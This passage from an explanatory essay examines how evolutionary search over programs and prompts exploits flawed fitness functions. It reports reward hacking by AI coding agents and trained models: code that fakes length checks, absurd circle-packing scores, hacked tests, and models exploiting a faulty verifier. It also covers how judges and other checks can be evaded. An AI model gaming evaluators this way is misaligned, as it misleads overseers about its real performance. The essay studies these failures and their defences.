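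Over ten runs per task, Dominated Novelty Search did significantly better than MAP-Elites with a walking robot and with a four-legged robot among obstacles. The two methods did about equally well with the four-legged robot on open ground, where nearly every cell was reachable. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues measured how many kinds of behaviour each method found and the total fitness of the candidates, not how soon it found the best one. Their results show that Dominated Novelty Search builds better collections, which may or may not help it escape a particular trap.

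### Should designers abandon objectives?

Lehman and Stanley end their paper by claiming, "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." Elsewhere they are more careful, saying it would be a mistake to conclude that novelty search is better than searching for an objective. They expect novelty search to struggle in tasks such as classifying patterns, where no constraint like a wall limits the possible behaviours.

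Lehman and Stanley's maze results show that a reasonable-looking objective can be worse than none, but not that every objective for the maze would fail. Their fitness function measured distance in a straight line, through the walls. Someone with a map could instead measure the distance a robot still had to walk, which would decrease steadily along the correct route. Lehman and Stanley would answer that we don't have such a map for ambitious problems. This is often true, but the same ignorance makes it hard to choose a good descriptor.

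In the maze experiments, novelty search still relied on the designer's knowledge of the goal. The goal was a place, and the descriptor recorded where each robot stopped, so a search that visited every region of the enclosed maze had to reach the one containing the goal eventually. Coiffard and colleagues' experiment with bumpers shows what can happen when the descriptor has little to do with the goal. The designer still has to know which differences in behavior matter, even without having to know which direction leads to success.

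This is an advantage when people understand the kinds of solution better than the route to the best one. An engineer may not know how a robot should learn to walk, but can guess that the timing of its steps will matter. The space of prompts or programs is more like the maze without outer walls. There are endless ways to write new nonsense, and a search that rewards unusual text could use all its evaluations on it. Competition within each cell helps, because a better candidate replaces a useless one of the same kind, but the search can still waste evaluations on cells that contain nothing useful.

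### When the archive believes a false label

A behaviour descriptor is also a proxy, because it measures a stand-in for the differences the designer cares about. This kind of proxy failed when the Pokémon agent watched moving water instead of exploring, since every ripple counted as a new screen.

ACES, the puzzle generator whose labelling model believed false claims about skills, shows the same problem in a quality-diversity archive. Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023), in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, wanted a varied set of hard but solvable Python puzzles. They listed 20 programming skills and gave a cell to each combination of up to five, for a total of 21,700. The system picks a target cell at random, shows a language model three puzzles from the nearest occupied cells, and asks for new puzzles that need the target skills.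 Another language model tries each puzzle 50 times. The system discards puzzles that it never solves and gives the rest a fitness of

100 · (1 − share of attempts that succeed)

A third step uses a language model to label the skills that the puzzle requires, which decides its cell.

The false claims appeared in early experiments, when the model writing the puzzles also wrote their descriptions. The mislabelled puzzles occupied rare cells with few neighbours, so the system often chose them as examples, and their false descriptions spread to later puzzles. Most of the puzzles that seemed to be new kinds differed only in their labels.

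Pourcel and colleagues reduced the problem by having the description written separately, without any mention of the target skills. The labelling model still reads a description as well as the code, not just the code as Dharna and colleagues later wrote. Pourcel and colleagues also measured diversity in ways the search did not use, because they expected any label from a language model to be exploitable in this way.

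The fitness score also had a possible loophole. A puzzle that accepted any answer with a probability of 1 in 50 would have a 64% chance of being solved at least once in 50 attempts, and one success would earn it a fitness of 98. Pourcel and colleagues point out this trick but did not see the model use it.

In Rainbow Teaming, the search for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, the cells worked but the fitness function could be exploited. It scored each prompt by the probability that a second model would classify the response as unsafe. Dharna and colleagues report that the search found prompts that led this second model to classify safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't work. Keeping an archive did not prevent this, because an exploit that works for one kind of prompt can work for many, and each cell keeps its own copy. The developers replaced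 the score with a judge that compares responses, which proved harder to exploit.

### A path to the wrong prompt

The six invented prompts for summarising reports show how diversity can solve the problem of deception and expose the problem of proxy fitness. A search that starts at candidate 3 and follows fitness gets stuck at candidate 1. Suppose MAP-Elites sorts the prompts into four cells by the length of the summaries they produce.

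| Cell | Candidates | Kept in the end | F | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 1 and 2 | 1 | 60 | 55 |
| Short | 3 | 3 | 52 | 45 |
| Medium | 4 | 4 | 44 | 40 |
| Long | 5 and 6 | 6 | 90 | 20 |

Candidate 4 survives because it has no competition in its cell, and it leads to candidate 5, the most useful prompt. But candidate 5 leads to candidate 6, which has a higher F and replaces it. The search has escaped the deception but returns the least useful prompt. Novelty search could also reach candidate 5, but if the designer then picked the prompt with the highest F, the result would be the same.

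A finer descriptor could preserve candidate 5. If the designer also recorded how much of each summary was copied word for word from the report, candidates 5 and 6 might fall into different cells, and the final archive would contain both. F would still rank candidate 6 first, so the designer would have to take one prompt from each cell and ask some readers in order to learn that candidate 5 is better.

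## Which safeguards against a flawed fitness function work?

A more varied archive doesn't correct F, but designers can try to repair F before the run, remove exploits during it or test the result afterwards. Most of these safeguards address misspecification and do little about deception. Measurement error is mainly handled by repeated tests, such as re-evaluating candidates that score well on a surrogate.

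### Fixing what the candidate could change

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) turned the contest into a fitness function and used a modified version of OpenEvolve to evolve training programs.

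A program that can change any part of its own code could easily cheat by training on the validation text or replacing the loss function with one that always returns a small number. The evaluator therefore overwrites the choice of training data, validation data and validation sequence length when the program runs. It also supplies its own loss function and blocks changes to the masks that control which tokens the model can see. Without those masks, the model could read the token it was supposed to predict.

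Overwriting a setting blocks every exploit that depends on changing it. Cloudcast's evaluator lacked this kind of protection because it took its prices from the program it was scoring. Overwriting also blocks legitimate improvements, such as the discovery of a better loss function, and Jin and colleagues accept this trade-off as necessary. They don't report how many exploits the guards blocked, so the case for these guards rests more on logic than on measurement.

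The guards protect the measurements but not the formula that combines them. The search ranked programs by average time per training step multiplied by final loss, and lower scores were better. Suppose one program takes 100 milliseconds per step and reaches a loss of 3.28, for a score of 328. Another takes 95 milliseconds per step and ends with a loss of 3.40, for a score of 323. The second program ranks higher, although it misses the target loss.

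Jin and colleagues applied the loss target separately when they compared training times. The best of about 900 programs took 172.68 seconds, and the record at the time was 175.2 seconds. They list a single time for each program, with no measure of variation between runs, so some of the 2.5-second lead could be due to the winner's curse.

### Review before the run

Designers can protect only the settings they think of. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) describes an interface for AlphaEvolve with a critique agent, a language model that checks an experiment for known weaknesses before the search begins. AlphaEvolve's developers had collected patterns that often led to exploits and put them in the agent's prompt. Users could also test the setup briefly before starting a search that might run for days.

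Eleven mathematicians used the interface for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the critique agent caught common exploits before the search started, but other exploits still emerged often. One participant said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

In one case, the evolved code defined a new kind of list with its own definition of length. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but that restriction didn't prevent the problem. In Python, getting an object's length can run code that belongs to the object, so the evaluator still relied on the candidate's code. An evaluator that accepted only a text file of numbers and counted them itself would not have this weakness.

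The study doesn't show how many exploits the critique agent prevented. Its evidence comes mainly from interviews, messages and logs, and Bäuerle and colleagues say there is limited evidence that such tools work. A review based on known patterns is also likely to miss new ones.

Participants had more success when they ran a short search, looked at the results and restarted with a revised evaluator. They mostly inspected the constructions and pictures of them, because the programs could be more than 1,000 lines long. Checking results between searches can catch exploits that nobody predicted, but it takes expert time and repeated searches. The participants had no strict limits on computing, so restarting was easier for them than it would be for most researchers.

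Fixing one fault in a fitness function can also introduce another. One participant wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible. A member of the AlphaEvolve team thought the score gave the search too little direction. The participant asked about partial credit for slicing most of the edges, which seemed a natural measure, but warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case." The team member then suggested a large penalty for missed edges, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions without ranking them above complete ones.

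### A second agent during the run

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that evolves programs and checks them for exploits during the search. One coding agent writes each program, and a second inspects its code after scoring. If the second agent judges that a program exploits the evaluator, Vesper removes it from the pool of possible parents.

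Vesper was tested on packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, where the score is the sum of the radii. Each condition had two runs with a budget of 40 million tokens. In some conditions, the agents could also search a database of earlier attempts. The second agent always used the weaker of the two models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

| Model writing the programs | Database | Programs flagged | Best valid score with detection | Best valid score without |
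|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

With the stronger model, results with detection tied those without it in one comparison in the table and were worse in the other, although Ishibashi and colleagues write that detection improved them. Detection did keep absurd scores out of the results. Without it, the stronger model's highest raw score was above 10 billion, and the researchers had to discard every score over 3 to report a valid one.

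That simple rule did much of what the second agent did. The circles can't cover more than the area of the square, so the sum of the 26 radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. An evaluator could reject any higher score without a language model. A subtler exploit, such as letting circles overlap slightly, could produce a score below the limit. A second agent or an exact geometric check would be more useful in that case.

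The exploits are surprising because the IBM audit found none on a similar circle-packing task. The difference may arise because Vesper's agents could read and run files in a copy of a repository that contained both the algorithm and the evaluation code, whereas OpenEvolve's language model only returns text. If the agents' access to the evaluation code caused the exploits, moving that code where they can't access it would be a more direct remedy than inspecting every program.

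The stronger model appears to have produced more exploits. Even without detection, the weaker model's highest scores were plausible, at 2.63598 and 2.63586, which suggests that a weak inspector was not simply missing its exploits.

Ishibashi and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, so some of the flagged programs may have been honest. But false alarms can't explain why the weaker model scored lower with detection, because the second agent flagged none of that model's programs. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the tokens spent on inspection, but these runs still produced nearly as many programs (87 instead of 90, and 101 instead of 110). With only two runs per condition, chance is at least as likely an explanation.

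### Judging models and held-out tests

Finding a judge's false alarms and misses requires checking its decisions. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, did this for coding agents on 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent could read and edit the tests, which made cheating easy. The researchers withheld 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to ten, and ran them after the agent finished. They also asked language models to judge the final code, and reviewed by hand the solutions that any method flagged.

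On unambiguous problems, where the tests accepted every correct answer, the GPT-4.1 judge made no errors and the GPT-5 judge made one, a false alarm. The paper concludes that judges are highly effective in clear cases and that held-out tests add little.

This conclusion rests on very few exploits. By the paper's count, 12 of the 308 solutions used to compare judges involved reward hacking. According to its percentages for each agent, only four of those 12 were on unambiguous problems. A judge that catches all four could still miss as many as 53% of such exploits, at the 95% confidence level.

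The held-out tests produced both false positives and false negatives. Across three agents, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics that solved only some cases, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. Three other heuristics passed every test, including the held-out ones, because the test cases didn't cover enough situations.

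A third check flagged changes to the test files. It would have caught GenProg deleting the answer files, but here it gave false alarms because Google's agent deleted the test script five times after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up.

These results transfer only partly to evolutionary search. Contest solutions are short and probably easier to judge than a large codebase. Gabor and colleagues cite another benchmark on which judges did much worse with real software projects. They also report that METR, which tests AI models, found that GPT-5 as a judge missed 16.7% of exploits and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest solutions.

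An evolutionary search also gives exploits many more chances to get past a judge. If a judge misses 5% of exploits at random and the search produces 100 of them, there is a 99% chance that at least one will pass. A judge that reads the code can also be misled by comments in it, as the labelling model was in ACES. Comments don't affect held-out tests, which only run the code.

Anthropic's agent submitted heuristics for 20.7% of the unambiguous problems, far more often than it hard-coded answers. A heuristic that handles only small inputs is a poor final answer, but it may be a useful stepping stone, so a search that removes such programs from the parent pool could make deception worse. It would be safer to let them reproduce and reject them only as final results.

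### When a safeguard becomes part of F

If a check affects which candidates reproduce, it becomes part of the effective fitness function, and any weakness in it is a new form of misspecification. When Ofria changed the test meant to filter his Avida programs, they adapted to the new test.

Whether evolutionary search defeats a check depends on what causes the check's misses. Suppose a judge removes 90% of exploits, and one exploit gets through in a population that reproduces by two-way tournaments. As the highest-scoring candidate, it has about two children per generation. If the judge's misses are random, an average of only 0.2 of these children survive, and the line soon dies out. But if the exploit passed because of a misleading comment, its children inherit the comment, so nearly all of them pass and the exploit spreads about as fast as it would without a judge.

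Even random misses can be a problem in a search with a permanent archive, because a single exploit that passes remains available as a parent unless the system inspects it again.

The clearest measurements come from reinforcement learning, which, like evolutionary search, reinforces whatever a faulty check accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO to train language models against a verifier that accepted some wrong answers. GRPO is a common method that samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The share of test responses that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

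The same pattern appeared in all five repetitions and with a different starting model. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before this training, so the models didn't have to discover the exploit. The experiment shows that a known weakness can become dominant in a run of only 320 sampled responses.

Fixing a flawed reward can lead the model to exploit the new one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques like those of human reviewers. The first reward was recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made, and the model learned to write far too many critiques. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalises irrelevant points. After longer training, the model kept repeating the same critique, and its reward for critiques rose while its reward for correct final judgements fell. The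 researchers then told the scoring model to look for repetition first.

A check avoids this adaptation if the search never uses its results. Candidates may still fail the check, but selection has not favoured those that fool it. This is why the re-execution audit could expose programs that had scored well throughout a search, and why funnel selection could detect overfitting that did not show in fitness on small tasks.

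However, such a check can't steer the search. If an exploit takes over early, the designer may learn of it only after the run has used its whole budget, and may have no good candidate to fall back on. One compromise is to check a sample of candidates during the run, without changing which ones reproduce, and to stop the run if failures become common. If earlier candidates were archived, the designer can then restart from one of them.

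Even an outside check loses some of its independence with repeated use, because a designer who reruns the search until something passes is selecting on the check by hand. Suppose the check wrongly passes 5% of exploits. If every run ends in a different exploit, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass within 20 runs. Keeping a last test for a single use avoids this, but if the result fails, the designer needs a new test.

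### Do evolution strategies resist reward hacking?

Changing the search method might also make exploits harder to find. Qiu and colleagues argue that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning because they climb the average reward of a cloud of models,

E[R(θ + σε)]

where R is the reward and σ sets the size of the random noise ε added to the weights θ. An exploit that works only for very particular weights has poor neighbours, so it adds little to this average.

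Suppose a model has one weight. An exploit earns a reward of 100 when the weight is within 0.1 of a certain value and nothing otherwise. A genuine solution earns 80 when the weight is within 3 of another value. The table gives the average reward of a cloud centred on each value.

| Noise σ | Exploit | Honest solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 68 | 80 |
| 1 | 8 | 80 |

With enough noise, the honest solution has the higher average fitness because its peak is wider. If the exploit had the wider peak, the same averaging would favor it over an excellent solution that needed precise weights. Averaging can also reduce deception by smoothing out small local optima, but it can't remove a wide slope that leads the wrong way.

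Qiu and colleagues propose a second mechanism. Reinforcement learning usually explores by sampling each token from the model's probabilities, which gives it many chances to find one that earns an undeserved reward. In their version of evolution strategies, each altered model always writes its most likely token, so all the variation comes from changes to the weights. They say their broader explanation, that noise in the weights smooths a jagged reward landscape, still lacks direct evidence.

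Their experiment compared evolution strategies with GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with four runs per setting. It used the reward for short answers described earlier, which depends only on length. GRPO can include a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved.

| Method | β | Nonsense answers | Mean reward | KL divergence |
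|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | In some runs | 0.867 | 0.861 |
| GRPO | 0.01 | In some runs | 0.871 | 1.354 |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | None seen | 0.911 | 1.591 |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | None seen | 0.881 | 1.384 |
| Evolution strategies, less noise | No penalty | None seen | 0.889 | 0.274 |
| Evolution strategies, more noise | No penalty | None seen | 0.919 | 0.813 |

The averages leave out models that hacked the reward, so they make GRPO with a weak penalty look better than it was. Evolution strategies earned similar rewards with no penalty and usually stayed closer to the original model. They have the practical advantage of not needing a search for the right penalty strength β, though a strong enough penalty also prevented nonsense answers with GRPO.

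Eight runs without an exploit are too few to establish that exploits are rare, because the true rate could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. The experiment also counted only short answers made of nonsense symbols as hacking. A wrong answer made of real words would not count, even if its length earned the maximum reward. Qiu and colleagues used KL divergence as an indirect measure of whether the model could still answer questions.

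*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the GRPO baseline in Qiu and colleagues' study. It used their code for evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO, and GRPO did better in seven of eight combinations of model and task. On the Countdown number puzzle with a small Llama model, evolution strategies scored 15.2%, close to the 16.8% that Qiu and colleagues had reported. GRPO scored 37.6%, while its best result in the earlier study was 14.5%. This suggests that GRPO could have done much better in the earlier study, at least on that task.

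Abdi and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO on accuracy and forgetting, so their results don't directly test the claim about reward hacking. But they found another way for F and U to diverge. When they trained a small Qwen model on Countdown with evolution strategies, its score stopped improving after about 200 iterations, while its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. GRPO caused no such decline. After 500 iterations, evolution strategies had also moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

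This is a loss for a designer who wants the model to keep its other abilities, but the Countdown reward doesn't reflect it. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict the low KL divergence that Qiu and colleagues measured, because the two studies used different tasks and models, and a large change in weights can leave some outputs almost unchanged. Abdi and colleagues tested only one earlier ability, and they note that a larger population should make the results more stable.

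*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) suggests that reward design can matter as much as the algorithm. It examines why some studies of evolution strategies needed about 30 altered models per step and others only one, and attributes most of the difference to how the studies designed and normalised their rewards. A comparison based on a single reward for short answers may therefore not generalise to other rewards.

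The version of Qiu and colleagues' paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, still claims "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking" in its abstract. Cognizant (2026), the company whose laboratory led the work, has repeated the claim. Neither is an independent replication. A stronger test would give both methods several flawed rewards, tune each equally well and count exploits over many runs. It should include exploits that work across a wide range of weights, since averaging does not protect against those.

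The argument also doesn't apply to systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. They score each program separately, so an exploit can win even if every small change to its code would break it.
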